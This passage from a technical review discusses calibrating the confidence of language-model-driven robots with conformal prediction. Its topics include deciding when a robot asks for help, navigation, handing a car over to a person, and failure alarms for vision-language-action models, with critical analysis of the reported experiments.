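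This agent mostly asks questions such as whether to turn left or go forward. The experiment therefore shows that training can reduce questions caused by a weak planner, but it provides little evidence about questions caused by vague instructions.

### Confidence without token probabilities

LAP's language-model estimate relies on token probabilities, and CoFineLLM also needs a model that the engineer can retrain. Many current proprietary models don't provide token probabilities or allow retraining, so the engineer has to estimate uncertainty from the model's stated confidence or from repeated sampling.

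Estimating a probability accurately by counting takes a great many answers. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that an error of at most one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires $(1.96/0.02)^2 = 9{,}604$ samples. But conformal prediction only needs to rank the answers, so they worked with 10 to 40 samples per question. With so few, many answers have the same frequency, and the threshold has to keep or drop them all together. Su and colleagues break these ties with two further measures:

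$$\text{nonconformity} = -F + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 S$$

$F$ is the answer's share of the samples, and $H$ is the entropy of the samples, which measures how scattered they are. $S$ is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common answer. If an answer makes up six of ten samples and the other four agree with each other, $H$ is 0.29. If the other four all differ, $H$ is 0.53 and the answer looks less trustworthy.

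On trivia questions with Llama 2 13B and an 80% target, this method produced sets of 2.19 answers on average, compared with 2.25 for standard conformal prediction with token probabilities. It did worse on web-search questions at a 65% target, averaging 5.33 answers compared with 4.61. In a separate test at 80%, adding the extra measures to frequency reduced the average set from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27, so frequency alone is a poor score.

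Sampling has a hard limit at the higher targets robots usually need. If the correct action never appears among the samples, the method gives it an infinite nonconformity score. If this happens in more than a share $\varepsilon$ of calibration scenarios, the robot can reach its target only by keeping every candidate. Entropy may also suit robots poorly. It adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a question, and that amount is larger when the samples are more scattered. It therefore removes the most answers when the model is least sure, which can leave the robot with a single candidate and no reason to ask.

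Derner compared substitutes for token probabilities on robot instructions. CATWAY estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then acts, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The three small models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each tested with and without reasoning. The table shows the average penalty on 441 household instructions, where the penalty is 1 for a needless question and 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction.

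| Basis for the decision | Model calls | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses to act, ask or refuse | 1 | 0.83 |
| Same, with the penalties in the prompt | 1 | 0.57 |
| Conformal set from ten votes | 10 | 0.40 |
| Stated probabilities | 1 | 0.39 |
| Ten votes | 10 | 0.37 |
| Stated probabilities and ratings | 2 | 0.33 |
| Ten votes and ratings (CATWAY) | 11 | 0.28 |

Derner fitted every method except the two prompts on 432 other labelled instructions. Ten votes did only slightly better than a single stated answer. Adding ratings, in which the model scores an instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, helped more. These scores can vary even when all ten votes agree.

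Without the ratings, calibration assigns the same probabilities to every instruction that gets ten out of ten votes for "clear". If it assigns more than about 3.6% to each of the other three conditions, acting has a higher expected penalty than asking, because the penalty for an unsafe act is so high. This happened with two of the six model configurations, and those robots never carried out a clear instruction without asking first.

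Stated confidence can be badly wrong before calibration. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), language models estimated quantities and gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges did so far less often, and more reasoning effort did not significantly help. Conformal prediction brought most of them close to 95%.

### What reasoning does to the scores

Many current models reason before they answer, which changes what a token probability measures. If the reasoning ends with "so the person must mean the plastic bowl", the model will give the letter for the plastic bowl a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied this effect in vision-language models in *The Cost of Reasoning*. They measured how well each kind of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than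 chance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems.

| | Accuracy | Probability of the answer | Model's "yes" when asked if it was right | Agreement among ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70–74% | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Version trained to reason | 80–81% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made their probabilities almost useless for spotting errors. To find out why, Welch and colleagues hid the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, using a different set of image questions. The ranking score for the answer's probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 they measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

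This could be another reason why IntroPlan's letter scores, which come after the model's reasoning, hardly predicted success when Yin and colleagues tested them.

Agreement among repeated answers is usually a better choice for a model that reasons, but the evidence is mixed. In Welch and colleagues' test on pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, agreement's score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found agreement slightly more informative with reasoning switched off, though this held on only three of five datasets. In Derner's household tests, a reasoning step made the votes more accurate and lowered CATWAY's average penalty by 0.13 to 0.15.

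### Which question to ask, and at what price

KnowNo's questions list whatever candidates remain. With many similar objects, it can be quicker to ask about a feature that divides them. Suppose a person could want any of four mugs: two red, one blue and one green. One of the red mugs is large and the rest are small. The robot's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 2 \text{ bits}$$

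Asking about colour identifies the mug half the time and leaves two red ones otherwise, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. Asking about size usually leaves three small mugs, for an average of 1.19 bits. Colour therefore has the higher information gain, at 1.5 bits compared with 0.81. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose features by information gain but also consider how easily a person can answer, because a hard question may produce a wrong answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to freely worded questions. A language model simulates how a user would reply under each possible meaning, which shows how well the question would separate the meanings.

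The robot must also decide whether any question is worth asking. *MIGU* (2026) assigns a reward $R$ to doing the right task and a cost $C$ to a yes-or-no question, and allows one question. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the probabilities of the two likeliest meanings. Acting at once is worth $R b_1$ on average. If a question separates those two meanings and the person answers correctly, the robot succeeds whenever either of them is right, so asking is worth $R(b_1+b_2) - C$. The robot should therefore ask when

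$$b_2 > \frac{C}{R}$$

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 30% of the value of the task. The rule resembles KnowNo's, but its threshold comes from this penalty, so the probabilities have to be calibrated.

The penalty for asking a question can vary. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), it rises sharply after each question and then falls steadily, which discourages the robot from interrupting again immediately. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) penalizes the robot for asking and for each object the person has to check.

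Telling a language model the penalty for asking a question is an unreliable way to control how often it asks. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested models that had to diagnose a robot's failure and could ask a person one question. Asking raised the accuracy of four models to between 70% and 81%. Without help, none did better than always giving the most common answer. As the stated penalty rose from 1 to 10, a sensible policy would have stopped asking at about 5.3, but no model adjusted to the penalty in this way. Qwen asked every time, while a Cosmos model asked in 11% or 89% of cases depending on the wording of the prompt. Derner's results are more encouraging. Including the penalties in the prompt lowered the average from 0.83 to 0.57, though CATWAY's separate calculation halved that lower figure.

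A separate calculation lets the operator change the penalty for asking a question without collecting new labels. Doubling this penalty lowers CATWAY's threshold for acting on an instruction that is either clear or ambiguous from 5/6 to 5/7.

Penalizing questions does not necessarily reduce their number. CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% when the model chose for itself. It carried out 72% of the clear instructions without asking, compared with 92% for the model alone. CATWAY still had the lower average penalty, because the penalty for acting on an ambiguous instruction is five times that for asking a needless question.

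## Experiments with robots that judge actions from camera images

KnowNo's guarantee assumes perfect perception and movement. A robot that works from its own cameras can fail in three other ways. The correct action may be missing from the choices, for example because the robot hasn't detected a second bowl. A choice may be described wrongly, such as "the bowl ends up in the microwave" for a movement that would leave the bowl on the edge. Or the robot may interpret the task correctly but lack the skill to do it.

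These failures add up, so if the prediction set omits the correct action in 10% of tasks, the robot misperceives the scene through its cameras in 5%, and the arm fails in 10%, the success rate could be as low as 75%. An engineer can calibrate the weakest part separately or the whole chain from image to movement.

### A margin for what the camera misses

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrated the obstacle detector of a four-legged robot that walks among chairs. The detector draws a box around each obstacle, and the planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. The calibration set is 400 rooms with known obstacle positions. For each room, the software finds the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow to enclose every obstacle. This amount is the room's nonconformity score, and conformal prediction turns the 400 scores into one enlargement for all new rooms.

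The boxes have to be large enough from every viewpoint in a fixed sample, not just from those along the robot's usual path. Larger boxes make the planner choose a different path, from which the detector sees the chairs at new angles. Images collected along the old path would no longer be exchangeable with the ones the robot sees. In 100 simulated rooms, the robot missed obstacles less often than the chosen limit allowed, for every limit tested. A version calibrated on errors averaged across viewpoints exceeded every limit.

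The guarantee also covers collisions if the obstacles stay still, the robot knows its own position and the planner is safe. The robot doesn't need to ask a person for help, because a box that is too large usually only causes a detour. There is no similar safety margin when the plan depends on whether there is a second bowl.

### From sampled movements to a question

Yuan and colleagues built Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS) in 2026. Its calibration covers more of the process, including the robot's skills, because the model can choose only among movements that the robot has generated. In one task, an arm has to put a cup into one of two bins.

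1. A control network, trained on 100 demonstrations, generates ten possible movements from the current camera images. Some may lead to the left bin and others to the right.
2. A second network, called a world model, predicts the camera images that would follow each movement.
3. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, describes each predicted outcome. The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
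4. Another vision-language model reads the instruction and gives each option a confidence score.
5. A calibrated threshold removes the options with low scores.

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to steer the arm with a hand controller. These corrections train a small extra network that adjusts the original movements. Because the adjustments change which movements the robot generates, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate afterwards.

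Unlike KnowNo's "an option not listed here", "none of the above" means that none of the ten movements would do what the user wants, so a better instruction may not help.

Each task involves two or three of these decisions, such as how to grasp the cup and where to put it. As in KnowNo's whole-task calibration, each sequence gets a single score, which comes from the valid option with the lowest confidence across all its decisions.

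The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. If the world model predicts that the cup will stand in the bin when it would actually tip over on the rim, the vision-language model can choose the right description and the robot will still fail. The calibrated threshold does not account for such errors. An engineer could include them by carrying out every candidate movement during calibration and labelling it by its real result, but this would take many more robot trials.

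### Adding up the user's possible intentions

Suppose a user says "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. When asked directly, a vision-language model gives nearly all its confidence to that hole. But if the user is left-handed, the correct option is "none of the above".

UPS therefore has the model list the user's possible intentions $\theta$, estimate how likely each one is given the instruction $\mathcal{L}$, and score every option separately for each intention. The final score of option $y$ is a weighted sum:

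$$P(y \mid \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Possible intention | Probability | Score for right-hand hole | Score for "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right-handed | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| User is left-handed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.68 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.30, both options remain and the robot asks which hole the user means. If the user answers the left one, "none of the above" scores 0.95, and the robot requests a physical correction. The question takes little effort to answer and avoids both a wrong insertion and an unnecessary request for the user to take over the arm.

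This only works if the model assigns a high enough probability to the less likely intention. If it had put the chance of a left-handed user at 10%, which is closer to the real share, "none of the above" would have scored 0.14, and the robot would have used the right-hand hole without asking. In the calibration data, the model divided its confidence more evenly, and both valid options scored at least 0.30 in almost all ambiguous cases.

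The model writes these probabilities as numbers. Yuan and colleagues also tried using the model's probabilities for the option letters, as KnowNo does, but these were often biased towards particular options and gave worse results.

### What 40 tests can confirm

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on the cup task, on inserting a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. Each task had 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, with a target coverage of 85%. Half the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin". A clear instruction counted as beyond the robot's skill if none of the ten movements achieved it.

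The experiments compared the intention score with two simpler scores. In plain prompting, the model scores the options directly, while in step-by-step prompting it first reasons about whether the instruction is ambiguous. The intention score with a conformal threshold reached at least 85% coverage and led to fewer questions than the other two. Step-by-step prompting often overestimated ambiguity, and the robot then asked for help in nearly 100% of cases. Plain prompting gave overconfident scores, and its coverage fell far below the target with some ways of building the prediction set.

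Forty tests are too few to confirm 85% coverage. If the prediction set includes all the valid options in 34 of 40 cases, the observed coverage is 85%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 94%. The small calibration set adds uncertainty. With 80 cases and the ordinary threshold, the 69th smallest score, true coverage typically differs from the target by about four points. Measuring coverage to within five points would take about 200 test cases, and measuring it to within two would take about 1,200.

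The evidence for individual types of case is weaker still. Each test set contained only about five clear instructions beyond the robot's skill. Even if UPS handled all five correctly, its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 55%. The cup and block tests also drew their instructions from the same lists as the calibration cases, so although the movements were new each time, these tests provide no evidence about instructions with new wording.

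Task success is separate from coverage. Forewarn, an earlier system, also has a vision-language model choose among predicted movements, but without calibration. The table shows the results of 40 trials of the cup task.

| | Task succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Moved and failed | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| UPS, before learning from corrections | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
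| UPS, after learning from corrections | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the 20 ambiguous trials, Forewarn moved and failed eight times and UPS twice, so asking questions seems to have prevented many failures. Learning from corrections raised the number of successes, but failed movements also rose from three to six, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The robot had stopped recognising any case as beyond its skill.

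Yuan and colleagues present the final 34 successes, or 85%, as support for their theorem. The match is partly a coincidence, because success also depends on the world model and the arm, which the theorem assumes work correctly. In the simulated nut task, the final count was 27 successes out of 40. They attribute the lower results on the nut and block tasks to how difficult it is to predict precise contact between objects.

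UPS also needed less physical help than two other ways of collecting corrections, as measured by the intervention rate, the share of movement steps that a person controls. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of its control network disagree.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
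| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger asks for help too often because its control networks can disagree about how to reach a cup even when every movement they suggest would work. The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. The rate counts a question in UPS as one movement step, however long the person takes to answer. But it also ignores the time a person spends watching the robot, and HG-DAgger requires constant attention. The next section covers another way to decide when a person should step in, which is for the robot to raise an alarm during a movement.

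### Following directions through a building

A navigating robot makes many more decisions per task than one that places a cup. In vision-and-language navigation, the robot follows directions such as "enter the second door" in a building it sees only through its camera. In the usual simulated version, the building is a network of photographed viewpoints. At each one, the robot moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

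The simplest calibration pools the steps from all routes and treats each as a separate example. This ignores the dependence between steps on the same route. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, instead use one score per route, taken from its worst step, which is KnowNo's solution for long tasks. They add an adjustment for how sure the model is at each step. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's favourite action, the score becomes

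$$\frac{1-p(a)}{2-p_{\max}}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Suppose the calibrated threshold is 0.5. When the favourite has a probability of 0.95, the prediction set keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.475. When the favourite has only 0.40, it keeps those with at least 0.20. The robot therefore considers more alternatives where the model is less sure.

The table shows average coverage per step for two navigation models, DUET and HAMT, in buildings outside the calibration data. The average size of the prediction set is in brackets.

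| Target | DUET, pooled steps | DUET, ENCP | HAMT, pooled steps | HAMT, ENCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% (2.6) | 96.5% (6.7) | 88.3% (2.4) | 94.3% (3.8) |
| 80% | 72.9% (1.4) | 93.6% (6.1) | 72.6% (1.3) | 88.8% (3.1) |
| 70% | 60.8% (1.0) | 89.7% (5.2) | 60.8% (1.0) | 82.5% (2.3) |

ENCP meets every target for single steps, while pooling meets none. However, ENCP is designed to cover whole routes, a much stricter goal, so it was bound to do better on single steps. It does this with larger sets. With HAMT, pooling at a 90% target covered 88.3% of steps with 2.4 actions per set, while ENCP at an 80% target needed 3.1 actions per set to cover 88.8%. An engineer who only cares about single steps could do as well by pooling with a stricter target.

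ENCP's advantage is its guarantee for whole routes, which held only when calibration and test routes came from the same pool. Over 300 random splits, average route coverage was within 0.2 points of the target. In new buildings, only one of six combinations of model and dataset reached the target. Coverage per step can be good even when route coverage falls short, because errors accumulate along a route.

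Feliren and colleagues also simulated requests for help in experiments with DUET. Because the prediction sets are large, the robot asks only when a set exceeds a chosen size. A simulated helper then supplies the correct action.

| When the robot asks | Help rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
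| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Set size is a useful sign that the robot may be in trouble. But if the robot acts while several options remain, coverage no longer guarantees success, because the correct action can be in the set and the robot can still choose another. The helper also knew the goal and the whole building and never made a mistake, whereas a person who sees only what the robot's camera shows may not know the way either.

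### Looking further and turning back

A robot that can move around can look for more information instead of asking for help. For example, if it cannot tell whether the stove is off, it can go and look. Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, used conformal prediction to decide when such a robot can stop exploring. The robot explores a home to answer a question with four possible answers, rules out answers as it goes, and stops when only one is left.

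Low confidence in an answer should count against it only if the current view is relevant. The researchers found that a vision-language model facing a blank wall often gives a confident answer anyway. They therefore multiply the model's doubt about each answer by its estimate of the view's relevance:

$$\text{relevance} \times (1 - \text{confidence in the answer})$$

The robot rules out an answer when this product exceeds a calibrated limit. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.1. When the robot views the dishwasher in question, relevance might be 0.9, which makes the product 0.81. When it views a wall, relevance might be 0.05, which makes the product about 0.05. For calibration, each exploration counts as one example, represented by the view with the highest product for the correct answer.

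With 300 simulated questions for calibration and 200 for testing, the robot reached a 58% success rate after 71% of the allowed steps. A robot that stopped when the relevance estimate passed a fixed threshold needed 85% of the steps to reach the same rate. On a physical robot, both methods answered four of six questions correctly, but six questions are too few to compare them.

Even with all the allowed steps, success was only about 60%, mostly because the model gave wrong answers to questions about things in plain view. Conformal prediction cannot correct these errors without outside help. This robot has no person to ask, so it has to guess if several answers remain when the steps run out. A strict target can keep the correct answer in the set without improving the final answer. Training the model on 300 of the questions helped more, raising success on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%.

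*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a chair or a toilet. A vision-language model scores each possible direction, and the robot takes the best one that passes a calibrated threshold. If none passes, the robot returns to an earlier junction and tries another direction.

Calibration uses 500 simulated searches. In each, the software explores the home and looks for the successful route whose lowest-scoring move has the highest score. If one route has scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 and another has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, it selects the second, and the search's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The resulting threshold keeps every move on the selected route available in at least the target share of new searches. Since the robot may try other directions first, the guarantee also requires that it can return and try everything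 it skipped, and that it has enough steps to do so. The method therefore suits walking through a home, where a wrong turn is easy to undo, better than tasks where a mistake can be permanent, such as microwaving a metal bowl.

The targets were low, at 70% in simulation and 55% on a physical robot. The table compares CPNav with the same robot without calibration.

| | Searches per method | Success without calibration | Success with CPNav |
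|---|---|---|---|
| First set of simulated homes | 200 | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Second set of simulated homes | 200 | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Two real apartments | 24 | 66.7% | 83.3% |

These results show little about coverage. Chen and colleagues measured how often the robot found the object, and the uncalibrated robot also exceeded the target in two of the three settings. In the apartments, successes rose from 16 to 20, which could easily be due to chance. The calibration for that test also came from simulated homes, so the guarantee holds only if real apartments are exchangeable with them.

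The evidence that the threshold saves time is stronger. With only 50 steps allowed in the first set of homes, the success rate was 73.0% with CPNav and 60.3% without calibration. With the full 200 steps, calibration reduced the average distance from 35.4 to 29.2 metres. STRIVE, another search method, succeeded slightly less often, at 82.5%, but travelled only 17.6 metres. Chen and colleagues attribute CPNav's longer routes to the thorough backtracking that its guarantee requires.

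### Handing over control of a car

A car often has no time to explore or turn back. In *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025), one language model proposes several paths from a text description of the traffic. A second model scores the paths, each labeled with a letter, and a threshold set from 5,000 calibration examples removes the unlikely ones. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the lowest expected risk of collision. Otherwise, it hands control to a person.

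The coverage test avoided the problem of missing options, because Doula and colleagues added the true path to the choices. Coverage still fell short of the target:

| Target | Measured coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 37% |

The shortfall at the 50% target is far too large to be explained by chance in sampling the 5,000 calibration examples. In use, coverage of a safe path could be even lower because the first model may not propose one.

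The proof that the car's final choice is safe also has a gap. Conformal prediction can make it likely that the set contains at least one safe path, but the car may pick a different path from it. SafePath treats paths as interchangeable when their written descriptions are similar, but two descriptions can be almost alike even though one path clips a parked car.

At a 90% target, raising the required similarity between paths from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the share of decisions handed to a person from zero to 35%. Doula and colleagues used 0.85 for their collision tests, so the car never handed over control. SafePath's average collision rate on recorded city scenes was 0.13%, compared with 0.20% without the conformal step and 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. Filtering the paths by score therefore seems to help, but the collision tests didn't measure whether handing over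 to a person makes the car safer.

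## Confidence and failure alarms in vision-language-action models

Unlike SafePath's car, which chose from a written list of paths, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into the robot's next small movement. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, describes each movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. If each number can take 256 values, there are $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, possible movements at every step. Other models, such as π0, generate continuous movements and provide no explicit probabilities for them, as Lee and Har (2026) explain in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

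Keeping only the most likely movements would not produce a useful question either, because many different movements can succeed. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) analysed 20,000 moments from expert demonstrations and found that movements from different demonstrations were further apart (0.272 on average) than the robot's movement was from the demonstrated one (0.158). A person would also struggle to choose between two slightly different ways of reaching for a cup. UPS avoids this problem by describing a few sampled movements in words. The alternative is to estimate whether the whole attempt will fail and hand over to a person if failure looks likely.

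### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a model's own probabilities predict success. For each of its seven numbers, OpenVLA gives every possible value a probability and picks the most probable one. The confidence score is the average of the seven winning probabilities:

$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \max_k p_k^{(d)}$$

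If the winning probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.99, the score is 0.83. OpenVLA learned these probabilities by imitating demonstrations, so they describe the next movement rather than the task's outcome. Experiments are needed to test whether they also predict the outcome.

The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, with 500 attempts in each of four task groups. Zollo and Zemel mostly used the confidence score from before the first movement, when the robot cannot yet have caused any damage. They sorted the attempts by confidence, split them into 12 equal bins and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate. The table gives this error in percentage points.

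| Model | Tasks | Success | Calibration error | Error with 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| OpenVLA | Long tasks | 53.2% | 38.1 | – |
| NORA | Spatial | 89.4% | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 86.0% | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 | 15.7 |

OpenVLA's confidence was least reliable on the tasks where the robot failed most. On the long tasks it succeeded about half the time, and its calibration error of 38 points suggests that it was overconfident, with an average confidence of around 90%. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of attempts, and since confidence cannot exceed 100%, nearly all of its 16-point calibration error must be underconfidence.

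The last column shows the effect of a prompt ensemble. A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example replacing "pick up the black bowl" with "lift the black bowl". The robot's model calculates a confidence score for each wording, and the average replaces the original score. The robot still acts on the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by 24% to 40% but hardly changed the other models' errors. The smallest errors are hard to interpret because, with about 42 attempts in each bin, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated robot an error of about 4 points.

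Zollo and Zemel also corrected the model's confidence in each of the seven numbers separately. The gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare, so the model's probabilities can be wrong by different amounts for different numbers. In the tests, calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven numbers. Platt scaling, a standard remedy, replaces a confidence $c$ with $\sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each number to a fifth of the labelled attempts, which lowered the error on the remaining attempts by almost 20% in some cases.

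But a confidence score can have a small calibration error and still not identify which attempts will fail. A robot that always reported 82.8% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on OpenVLA's Spatial tasks but useless for deciding when to hand over. The Brier score can reveal this problem. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Always reporting 82.8% would give 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142, while OpenVLA scored 0.150, or 0.145 with the rewordings. By this measure, its confidence before the first movement was slightly less useful than its average success rate.

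Calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. After a robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete the task, the model can still give its next movement a high probability.

### An alarm band from successful attempts

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate detector to predict whether a robot's attempt will succeed. The detector takes as input the vision-language-action model's internal features, which are the numbers in the last layer that the model uses to compute a movement. In π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, features from failing attempts at different tasks fell in the same region of feature space, which suggested that one detector could cover many tasks.

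The detector is a small neural network that adds less than a millisecond per step. One version gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total as its failure score. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Training raises the scores of failed attempts and lowers those of successful ones. Each attempt needs only one label, success or failure.

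A normal score can change during an attempt, so the alarm threshold changes too. Conformal prediction sets it using only successful attempts:

1. For each time step $t$, the software calculates the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $s_t$.
2. For each calibration attempt, it finds the moment when the score was furthest above the average, measured in spreads. The height of this peak is the attempt's nonconformity score.
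3. It sorts the peaks and selects the $k$-th smallest, $q$, with $k$ as in ordinary conformal prediction. The alarm goes off whenever a new attempt's score exceeds $\mu_t + q\,s_t$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration attempts and the limit on false alarms is 10%. The 18th smallest peak then sets how far above the average a score can rise before the alarm goes off. Suppose that peak is 2 spreads. If the average score at step 50 is 0.20 with a spread of 0.05, the alarm threshold is 0.30. If the average at step 150 is 0.30 with a spread of 0.10, the threshold is 0.50. A score of 0.40 would therefore set off the alarm at step 50 but not at step 150.

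Each attempt contributes a single peak, as in KnowNo's calibration for long tasks. If a new successful attempt is exchangeable with the calibration attempts, it has at most a 10% chance of ever setting off the alarm.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, because the calibration uses only successful attempts. If the detector's scores were random, at most 10% of successful attempts would still set off the alarm, but the detector would catch only about 10% of failures. An engineer could instead calibrate on failed attempts and choose a threshold that catches at least 90% of them, but the calibration would then not limit false alarms. Whether one threshold can both catch most failures and limit false alarms depends on how well the scores separate failures from successes, which engineers can learn only by testing.

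### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Gu and colleagues measured this separation by the AUC, the chance that a random failed attempt scores higher than a random successful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table compares the running-total version of SAFE with the best alternative in each column. These alternatives all work by comparing features with those of stored attempts.

| | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
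|---|---|---|
| Simulation, SAFE | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Simulation, best alternative | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Physical arm, SAFE | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Physical arm, best alternative | 80.4% | 60.3% |

The physical tests used a Franka arm and 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The fall to 64.2% on unseen tasks is a serious weakness because robots most need an alarm on such tasks. According to Gu and colleagues, vision-language-action models succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at unfamiliar ones.

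Unseen tasks also break the assumption behind the false-alarm guarantee, because the calibration attempts all come from seen tasks. In three of the five test settings, SAFE raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than the chosen limit.

People watched recordings of failed attempts and marked when they would have intervened, to judge how early the alarms came. SAFE often raised its alarm before that point. With a 15% limit on false alarms, it flagged 40% of π0-FAST's simulated failures after only one time step. That is too early for the robot to have dropped an object, so the alarm more likely reflects a difficult task or starting position, which would be a good reason to ask for help before the robot moves.

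Some failures had no visible cause until the end, because the robot ran out of time. The LIBERO simulator stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so failed attempts last longer, and a detector could tell them from successes perfectly just by counting time steps. To keep this from distorting the results, Gu and colleagues cut all LIBERO attempts at a task to the same length before calculating the AUC.

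### Four newer signals

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including a good start. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, instead train each prediction of success, $f_t$, to match the next one. Only the last prediction has to match the outcome $y$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(f_t - f_{t+1})^2 + (f_T - y)^2$$

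If the robot drops a pot halfway through, the low predictions after the drop lower the predictions just before it. Predictions for earlier moments can stay high if similar moments in other attempts led to success.

On unseen tasks in the Franka recordings, this training lowered the Brier score of SAFE's recurrent version from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of those attempts were successes, so always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the original detector. The AUC rose from 57% to 68%. However, the new training clearly raised this detector's AUC on unseen tasks in only two of the six benchmarks. The method can also work from action probabilities alone, which helps when internal features are inaccessible. But a predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated tasks had an AUC of only 54% on recordings from a physical WidowX arm.

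Lee and Har make four copies of the model with small random changes to its weights, then measure how much the movements planned by the original and the copies differ. If the training data determine the right movement well, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the planned movement. Differences among movements sampled from one unchanged model are less informative, since they may arise only because several movements would work.

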